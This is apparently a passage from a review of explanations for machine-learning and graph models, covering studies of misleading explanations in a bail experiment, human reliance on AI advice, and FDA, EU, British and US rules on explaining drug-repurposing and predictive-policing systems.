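After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until the trial. Lakkaraju and Bastani had records of about 32,000 defendants whom state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. Each record contained 37 features, such as age, past arrests and whether the person paid rent. Defendants counted as "risky" if they fled or committed a new crime after their release.

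The researchers recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, and asked them which features a model should use. The students objected most to race and gender. They most wanted the model to consider whether defendants had been in jail before and whether they had previously failed to appear in court.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that instead used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted most. One rule classified any African American man who did not pay rent as risky. The model classified 83 percent of new cases correctly. An algorithm then produced three explanations, each a different list of rules whose outputs closely matched the model's.

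In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, chosen at random. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Match with the model's outputs | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
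| Explanation 1 | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups were small. The percentages fit 1 of 11 students, 7 of 10, 1 of 10 and 8 of 9, a total of 40, although 41 took part. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the model's own rules and explanation 3 in fewer than one in a thousand experiments of this size. The difference between explanations 1 and 3 is only one or two people, so it does not show that adding jail and court history increased trust further. The students' written reasons also focused on whether race and gender appeared.

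The students who saw explanations 1 and 3 were misled even though the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Their mistake was understandable, since nothing on the page suggested that the model used race. The experiment measured trust in a model as a whole, and none of the students decided whether to release a defendant.

### How a close match can hide race

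Lakkaraju and Bastani measured the match by fidelity, the share of cases in which the explanation $E$ and the model $B$ give the same output:

$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr\big[E(x) = B(x)\big]$$

Fidelity compares only outputs, not the reasons for them. Suppose a model uses only group membership and classifies everyone in group 1 as risky. Almost everyone in group 1 lives in the north of the city, and almost everyone in group 2 in the south. An explanation that is not allowed to mention group membership can use the address instead and still match most of the model's outputs.

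| Number of defendants | Group | Address | Model: risky if in group 1 | Explanation: risky if in the north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | north | risky | risky |
| 2 | 1 | south | risky | not risky |
| 1 | 2 | north | not risky | risky |
| 49 | 2 | south | not risky | not risky |

The two rules agree on 97 of the 100 defendants, about the same match as for explanation 1. But the explanation relies on addresses, which the model never uses, and leaves out the groups, which the model does use. A reader who sees a fidelity of 97 percent has no reason to look for the three defendants on whom the rules disagree.

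If the two features always went together, the match would be perfect, and no list of past cases could distinguish the rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this and also give a bound for imperfect correlations. They imagine a substitute model that uses only features the users accept. The disagreement between the original model and an acceptable explanation is then at most

$$d + 2r + a$$

$d$ is how often the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model, $r$ is how often the substitute disagrees with the model, and $a$ is the accuracy lost when the explanation of the substitute must use only acceptable features. If $d$ and $r are each 1 percent and $a$ is 0.5 percent, an acceptable explanation can match the original model in at least 96.5 percent of cases.

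To produce explanation 3, the researchers removed race and gender from the conditions the algorithm could use and rewarded it for including jail and court history. A developer could create a similar explanation without meaning to deceive anyone, for instance by following a company policy against displaying sensitive data.

A tester with access to the model can expose the substitution by changing a defendant's group but not the address. In the example, this changes the model's output for every defendant, while the explanation implies that it should change for none. Lakkaraju and Bastani tried a related remedy with the six remaining students, who could ask for explanations of how the model treated different races and genders. Only one of them trusted the model. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that users are harder to mislead when they can choose what to ask about the model.

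### Neighbours that reveal race

Deleting race from a person's record does not necessarily stop a GNN from using it, because the GNN also uses information from the person's neighbours in the graph. Suppose a graph links people whom police arrested together, like the one behind the first version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List. If there are two racial groups and each person has five associates, each with an independent 80 percent chance of sharing that person's race, the majority race among the associates matches the person's own about 94 percent of the time. Even if the developer deletes race from every record, the associates' addresses may still reveal much of it.

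An explanation of such a model might highlight three associates. It could be faithful in the sense used in Agarwal and colleagues' audit, because keeping those three edges preserves the score. But a reader would probably conclude that the score depended on the associates' crimes, when it depended on their race. The explanations in the bail experiment named features that the model did not use, whereas this one identifies the right neighbours but does not show which of their attributes affected the score.

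The audit's test of counterfactual fairness could miss this too, because it flips the sensitive feature of the person being scored. If the model gets information about race only from that person's associates, the flip won't change the score. A better test would replace the associates with people of another race who have similar criminal records and check whether the score changes.

In drug repurposing, if proteins P and S bind almost the same drugs, a path through P may look like a good explanation of a model that relies on S. A laboratory scientist who then finds that the drug's effect on P doesn't help treat the disease may abandon a drug that would have worked through S.

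### Explanations and wrong predictions

The law students judged a whole model, whereas a clinician or police analyst usually has to judge one prediction at a time. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) tested whether explanations help with this. About 100 people in each condition judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. People working alone were right 82 percent of the time, and the AI 84 percent. Accuracy was 89 percent for people who saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 percent for those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation.

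The average combined two opposite effects. Compared with showing only the AI's confidence, explaining its answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The same happened with questions from the American law school admission test. But with book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot these mistakes, so participants learned to be wary of the AI.

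*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) showed, in an experiment about food, that trust is a poor guide to which explanation helps people catch more errors. Participants were asked whether the fat content of a meal in a photograph exceeded a given percentage. A simulated AI gave the right answer for three-quarters of the meals and explained each answer either by listing the ingredients it had recognised or by showing four similar meals.

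| Explanation | Trust (1 to 5) | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of ingredients | 3.68 | 81% | 48% |
| Four similar meals | 3.44 | 78% | 63% |

The photographs could reveal a mistake, as when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce and showed similar meals of the wrong food. A developer who used a trust questionnaire to choose between the two formats would have picked the one that helped people catch fewer errors. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust, but that cannot show whether people trusted the right predictions.

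*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies of yes-or-no decisions to estimate the average effect on accuracy. It expresses the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary between people.

| Comparison | Participants | Average gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
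| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The first comparison includes the benefit of the AI's predictions, so only the second shows what explanations add. If people's scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a gain of 0.09 is about one point. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in those with a high risk it was 0.28. The 25-point advantage of paths over a score alone in the small study of clinicians using TxGNN is far above this range, which is a good reason to repeat that study before relying on it.

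Haag's measure also combines accepting right predictions with rejecting wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the two separately. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another, but their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The gain is therefore not evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed the AI more often when it gave neutral or mildly persuasive explanations than when it gave only a prediction, but the type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy.

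Results from medical studies are just as mixed. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of explanations and performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, participants estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's estimate reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7, and adding an explanation did not reduce it significantly further. Some participants did better with explanations and others did worse.

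Explanations did improve performance in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025), which asked 4,302 people recruited online to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. The sample is much larger than in most such experiments, but the participants were lay people, so the result does not carry over directly to clinicians.

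### Learning from outcomes

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. One possible reason for this weak average effect is that participants rarely find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed these data, counting them as 74 studies, and found that only ten had given participants feedback on the correct answers.

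When participants received both explanations and feedback, they and the AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations (95 percent credible interval −0.18 to 0.48). When they received explanations without feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations (−0.48 to −0.11). Feedback made no clear difference without explanations.

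This is promising, but only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Even when a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, that does not show that the explanations were responsible. Bansal and colleagues gave participants feedback after every answer, and the participants outperformed the AI, but they did just as well when they saw only the AI's confidence.

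If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations should be most useful where users soon learn the outcome. A laboratory scientist who tests a predicted drug usually soon learns whether the prediction was right. A judge learns whether released defendants return to court, but not what the jailed ones would have done. Similarly, when police patrol a district and no crime occurs, they can't tell whether the patrol prevented one.

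### When checking costs less than the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) offers a different reason for the disappointing results. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefits of checking it, and that many explanations take about as much effort to check as doing the task itself. For example, reading an explanation of the answer to a comprehension question can take as long as reading the passage.

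They tested this with mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80 percent of the time. In some conditions, it also highlighted its route through the maze, and whenever the AI chose the wrong exit, the route crossed a wall. They measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the size of the maze should matter. Suppose a user loses the equivalent of 20 minutes for each wrong answer they accept. If one answer in five is wrong, a user who accepts every answer loses an average of four minutes per maze. A user who checks the route must also solve the maze the one time in five that the route is wrong.

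| Maze and explanation | Accept the answer | Solve without help | Check the route, then solve if it fails | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, highlighted route | 4 min | 1 min | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 min | Check |
| Large, highlighted route | 4 min | 8 min | 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 min | Check |
| Large, written directions | 4 min | 8 min | 5 + 1.6 = 6.6 min | Accept |

Without an explanation, this user would solve the small maze and accept the AI's answer for the large one. The highlighted route therefore helps the user catch errors only in the large maze. If an accepted error wasted 50 minutes instead of 20, accepting every answer would waste ten minutes per maze on average, and solving even the large maze without help would be worthwhile.

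The results mostly fit this account. In the first experiment, with 340 participants, highlighted routes reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but not in the smallest. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected a reduction in medium-sized mazes but did not find one. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than the AI's answer alone. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. Raising the reward from one cent to 50 cents per correct maze also reduced over-reliance.

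These experiments show that explanations can help people reject wrong answers, but only when the task is hard, the explanation is easy to check, and a wrong answer comes with a visible fault. The researchers guaranteed the last condition by making every wrong route cross a wall. Explanation 3 in the bail experiment had no visible fault, and checking its rules more carefully would not have revealed the model's use of race.

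*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) similarly argues that an explanation improves individual decisions only if it lets people verify the answer, and that its faithfulness is largely irrelevant to this. Its table lists 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together outperformed either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they did equally well without explanations. Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the pattern would be more convincing if people who did not know the results had done this.

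They limit their claim about faithfulness to individual decisions. If an AI highlights a valid route to an exit, the user can accept the exit even if the AI found it another way. But someone deciding whether to deploy a bail model needs to know whether it uses race, and an explanation that substitutes another convincing reason would hide that.

Explanations of graph models make it easier to check the inputs, such as a recorded arrest that never took place, than the prediction. A path in a knowledge graph from a drug through a protein to a disease can be correct at every step even though the drug does not work. A clinician can therefore confirm that each edge has a published source without verifying the prediction. Such a path proves much less than a valid route through a maze, which shows that the exit is the right one. Highlighted districts also do not let an officer check whether a burglary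 will happen tomorrow.

### Experiments with graph explanations

Several studies have asked people about explanations of graph models without testing whether those people reject wrong predictions. In *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021), participants rated how well a small subgraph reproduced the prediction a GNN made from a larger graph. In a survey reported in *GraphXAIN* (2024), 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners rated explanations of GNN predictions on qualities such as convincingness. Buçinca and colleagues' results are a reason not to treat such ratings as evidence of better decisions.

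*GraphLIME* (2020) examines whether a user should trust a particular prediction, but only with simulated users. The researchers marked 30 percent of the features as untrustworthy and assumed that every user would recognise them. The law students in the bail experiment recognised race as a bad reason just as reliably, but this did not help those whose explanation left race out.

*LLM4Trust* (2026) comes closer to a decision experiment. Twenty volunteers looked at a network of who trusts whom and judged how much one member trusted another, with and without a step-by-step explanation written by a language model. The researchers hid the model's answer so that people would read the explanation carefully. The experiment could therefore test whether explanations help people solve the task, but not whether they help people reject a wrong answer from the model.

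The clinicians who used TxGNN had to accept or reject a graph model's predictions, but few of those predictions were wrong. A stronger experiment would include more wrong predictions and tell clinicians the outcome after each decision. Some clinicians would see faithful paths, and others would see equally plausible paths that the model had not used. If both groups rejected the same share of wrong predictions, the faithfulness of the paths would have made no difference to their decisions.

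## Legal duties to explain in drug development and policing

A company that wants to market a drug for another disease must show a regulator that the drug works, but it doesn't have to explain why a model suggested the drug. In most places, police can act on a crime forecast without showing a regulator that the forecast is right. The rules on policing limit which predictions police may make about people and sometimes entitle those people to an explanation.

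This section uses two invented systems to compare the rules. DrugRank is a GNN that ranks approved drugs as treatments for rare diseases and gives a path in its graph to explain each suggestion. LinkScore uses records of whom police have arrested together to estimate how likely a person is to commit a violent crime. It resembles the first version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List, except that the Chicago model estimated the risk of becoming a homicide victim.

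### Proof that the drug works

Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can approve a drug only if there is "substantial evidence" that it is effective. The evidence has to come from adequate and well-controlled studies, including clinical trials. The same standard applies when a company seeks approval for a new use of an old drug.

Suppose DrugRank ranks an arthritis drug first for a rare lung disease. Before testing the drug in patients to win approval for this use, a company must send the FDA an application with a rationale for the study, which could include DrugRank's path. After that, the trial matters far more than the path. If patients do much better on the drug, or no better, whether the path faithfully explains the ranking won't affect approval.

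The FDA's labelling rules allow for drugs whose mechanism is unknown, but the label must state this. Baricitinib could therefore receive full approval for COVID-19 based on its trial results while its antiviral effect was still in doubt.

This arrangement suits drug repurposing, because a trial can expose a bad suggestion whatever caused it. But trial participants bear the risk of a badly chosen drug. American rules on informed consent entitle them to know the study's purpose, its foreseeable risks and the alternatives. The rules do not mention explanations of why a model suggested the drug.

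### The FDA's test of a model's credibility

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers models that produce information to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It defines credibility as trust, established through evidence, in a model's performance for a particular context of use. The context of use is the model's role in answering a specific question, so a model can be credible for one purpose but not another.

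The guidance sets out seven steps. A company first defines the question and the context of use. It then assesses model risk, which depends on how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence (its influence) and how much harm a wrong decision could do (its consequence).

In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone determines which trial participants may go home after a dose instead of staying for 24 hours. The model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the model risk is high. In another example, a model checks how full the vials of an injectable drug are. A wrong volume could also do harm, but staff measure a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and its risk is medium.

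In the remaining steps, the company plans tests that match the risk, runs them, reports the results and decides whether the model is adequate. If it is not, the company can add other evidence to rely less on the model, test the model more thoroughly, or abandon that use.

The FDA acknowledges that people may find it hard to understand how a model reaches its conclusions. It addresses this through "methodological transparency", a detailed account of how the company developed the model. The information it may request includes the model's architecture, training data and error rates, but not explanations of individual predictions. When a person is involved in the decision, the agency also wants companies to evaluate the person and the model together, which most studies of graph explanations do not do.

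The guidance excludes drug discovery, so it would not apply to DrugRank's suggestion of the arthritis drug. But it would apply if the company later submitted DrugRank's output as evidence, for example to argue that the drug is unlikely to damage the lungs.

Even then, the company would face recommendations and not binding rules. In mid-2026, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described the guidance as a draft, although the comment period had closed in April 2025, as Henderson notes in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*. Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, reports plans for further guidance on AI software in manufacturing and clinical investigations, which would not cover discovery either. The departures of the FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer have made the timetable harder to predict,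 according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) describes an FDA rule that expressly counts computer modelling as nonclinical testing, alongside tests on cells and animals. The rule should take effect in February 2027 unless the agency withdraws it after significant objections. Companies could then more easily cite a model's predictions in the evidence they submit before human trials, but they would still need trials to show that a drug helps patients.

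### European principles and the research exemption

In January 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA published ten shared principles for AI in drug development. Two of the principles in the EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) mention explainability. Under these two, developers should consider explainability along with predictive performance when they design a model, and users and patients should receive plain-language information about the model's explainability. The principles are not binding and do not specify how to test whether an explanation is faithful.

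As Henderson points out, the EMA's framework covers discovery, unlike the FDA's draft. In its 2024 reflection paper on AI in the medicines lifecycle, the agency treats discovery as low-risk because a poor model there mainly harms the company using it. Stricter standards apply if the results become part of the evidence for a drug. The agency prefers interpretable models, but accepts an opaque one if the developer shows that interpretable models do not perform well enough.

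The EU AI Act is binding, but Article 2 exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. The exemption should cover DrugRank if laboratory scientists used it only to choose experiments. Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) says that most uses of AI in developing medicines fall outside the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

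The exemption would no longer apply if a company sold DrugRank to hospitals for choosing treatments. The software might then count as a medical device, and the Act treats many such devices as high-risk. The duties for high-risk devices begin in August 2028.

### Off-label prescribing

Once a drug is on the market, a doctor can usually prescribe it for an unapproved use. The FDA's rules on investigational drugs expressly exempt such prescriptions in ordinary medical practice. The pain specialist in the TxGNN user study who said he would try a suggested drug on some of his patients could therefore do so without a trial.

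Off-label prescribing is the main gap in the legal protection. DrugRank's reasons can legally go unexamined because a trial is supposed to test the drug, but an off-label prescription can reach a patient without one. Medical liability and professional standards still apply. In Britain, for example, the General Medical Council's prescribing guidance requires doctors to be satisfied that there is enough evidence or experience to show the medicine is safe and effective. A path through a knowledge graph would hardly meet that standard by itself.

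American law gives DrugRank's developer one strong reason to provide explanations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain software that recommends treatments to health professionals is not a medical device. One condition is that professionals can "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. DrugRank's paths might help it meet this condition and avoid device regulation, but the statute doesn't expressly require the paths to be faithful to the model.

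The rules also depend on who supplies the software. Legal 500's *FDA Finalizes Guidance On Prescription Drug Use-related Software* (2026) explains that the FDA treats what users see as drug labelling if a drug company distributes the software and the output concerns its own product. If the arthritis drug's manufacturer offered DrugRank to doctors, a screen recommending the drug for lung disease could therefore count as promoting an unapproved use. The guidance generally does not cover software from a university or another independent developer, even if it shows the same screen.

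In the EU, a patient harmed by commercial software may have another way to get information. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once the injured person presents a plausible claim. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the injured person must still show that a defect is likely. Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026) goes further than the directive by extending the presumption to manufacturers that cannot explain an output.

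### Predictions about people and places in the EU

Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone using personal data, for instance to predict their behaviour. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

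LinkScore would very probably be illegal under this article. It predicts offending from a person's place in a network, and an arrest alongside someone else is not evidence of a future shooting. A police force might add other information and have an officer review each score, then argue that the prediction no longer depended "solely" on profiling. Courts will have to decide how much the officer must contribute, since an officer who approved every score would change nothing in practice.

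The result changes if LinkScore predicts who will be a victim. The Act lists tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a crime victim as high-risk systems, so police may use them under certain conditions. The first Chicago model would belong in this category, even though officers also searched its list for suspects after shootings. Two models with the same network and almost the same arithmetic could have a different legal status depending on what they are said to predict. An authority would need to check how police used the scores as well as the model's stated purpose.

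The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices confirm that the ban generally does not cover forecasts of places. The high-risk list does not mention them either, so there may be no duty under the Act to explain a GNN's burglary forecasts for districts to residents. When Dutch intelligence officers themselves attached a suspect's name to a CAS forecast, the ban would probably not have covered that step. The ban could apply to a system that automatically scored residents according to the forecast for their district, because it would make predictions about people.

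### Duties in force and duties postponed to 2027

In July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for the listed police uses now apply from 2 December 2027.

| Provision of the AI Act | Effect on police systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Bans predictions of offending based solely on profiling or personality traits | 2 February 2025 |
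| Article 13 | Developers must supply information that lets police interpret the output | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 | Trained staff must oversee the system and be able to override it | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 27 | Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before use | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | People affected by certain decisions can obtain an explanation | Disputable before 2 December 2027 |

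The duty of human oversight covers some of the problems found in the experiments on reliance. Staff must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and decide not to follow it. Information that met Article 13 might have helped the Dutch intelligence officers, but the article would probably not have applied to CAS, because CAS scored places.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives the clearest right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a user bases on the output of a listed high-risk system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A neighbourhood patrol would rarely qualify, but a home visit might, depending on its consequences. Where the right applies, the person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the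 main elements of the decision, but the police would not have to reveal every weight in the model.

The starting date is disputable because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties, but Article 86 is in a different one. A person who invoked the right before December 2027 would probably face an argument over whether it applied yet. The right does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so a patient could not use it to demand an explanation of DrugRank's output.

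Until then, people scored by police depend mainly on the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which member states have put into national law. It lets people request the data police hold about them and have errors corrected. It also prohibits fully automated decisions with serious adverse effects unless a law authorises them and provides for human intervention. A recital adds that safeguards should include an explanation of the decision, but recitals guide interpretation and do not create rights by themselves.

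### British and American rules on policing

Britain has no equivalent of the EU ban. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, people can ask police for the personal data held about them and for corrections to it, with exceptions to protect investigations. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 revised the rules on significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The person affected must generally receive information about the decision and be able to contest it. These safeguards might not apply if an officer considered each LinkScore result before deciding whom to visit.

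The duty to consider equality gives British police a reason to examine a model even when nobody asks for an explanation. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had not done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier's commercial secrecy did not excuse the force. A force using LinkScore would face the same problem if the supplier refused to let it test whether a person's associates revealed that person's race.

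In *Crime mapping in the AI era*, Sampson describes a planned £4 million interactive crime map of England and Wales and argues that accurate public data can correct people's assumptions about crime. The map would let residents compare streets, but it would not explain why police patrol a particular street unless they also published the forecast and their reasons for following it.

The United States has no general federal law that requires police to explain their forecasts. Watford reports in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (2026) that state legislatures and police departments are still developing rules, and that some agencies have adopted internal policies or guidance for particular products.

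Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020 unless the city council approves a system. Before the city can use a system to score anyone, it must justify it, and the council must find that scientific research supports the technology, that it protects civil rights and that it will not perpetuate bias. The ordinance is broader than the EU ban because it covers forecasts of places as well as people.

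New York City relies on disclosure. Its Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act requires the police department to publish a policy on the use and impact of each surveillance technology and invite comments. The law defines such technology mainly by the collection or processing of video, location, biometric and similar data, so whether it covers a score calculated from arrest records is debatable. Even if it does, a published policy would explain how police use LinkScore in general but not why a particular person has a high score.

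### Who could demand an explanation

| Person | System | What they could demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA reviewer | DrugRank | How the company built and tested the model | Only if the company uses its output as evidence |
| Clinician | DrugRank | The basis of a recommendation, if the developer wants the American exemption | No general right to a faithful explanation |
| Patient | DrugRank | The doctor's account of risks and alternatives | No right to the model's reasons |
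| Person scored in the EU | LinkScore as a prediction of offending | An end to the use of the system, through a complaint to the authorities | Police may dispute that it relies solely on profiling |
| Person scored in the EU | LinkScore as a prediction of victimhood | Personal data now, and an explanation of a significant decision under Article 86 | The right to an explanation may not apply before December 2027 |
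| Person scored in Britain | LinkScore | Personal data and corrections | Exceptions for investigations, and weaker safeguards once an officer is involved |
| Resident of a patrolled district | A forecast of places | Public records, where local law allows | Usually no decision about the resident personally |

Data protection law is little help to a patient with DrugRank, because the model ranks drugs for a disease and may not contain any information about the patient. The problem with LinkScore is that checking a person's score can require records about other people, as it did for Tom in the invented Chicago network.

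Police in the EU could withhold such records to protect those people or an investigation. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, Tom could then ask the data protection authority to check the processing for him. The authority might tell him only that it had carried out the necessary checks, but he could challenge that answer in court.
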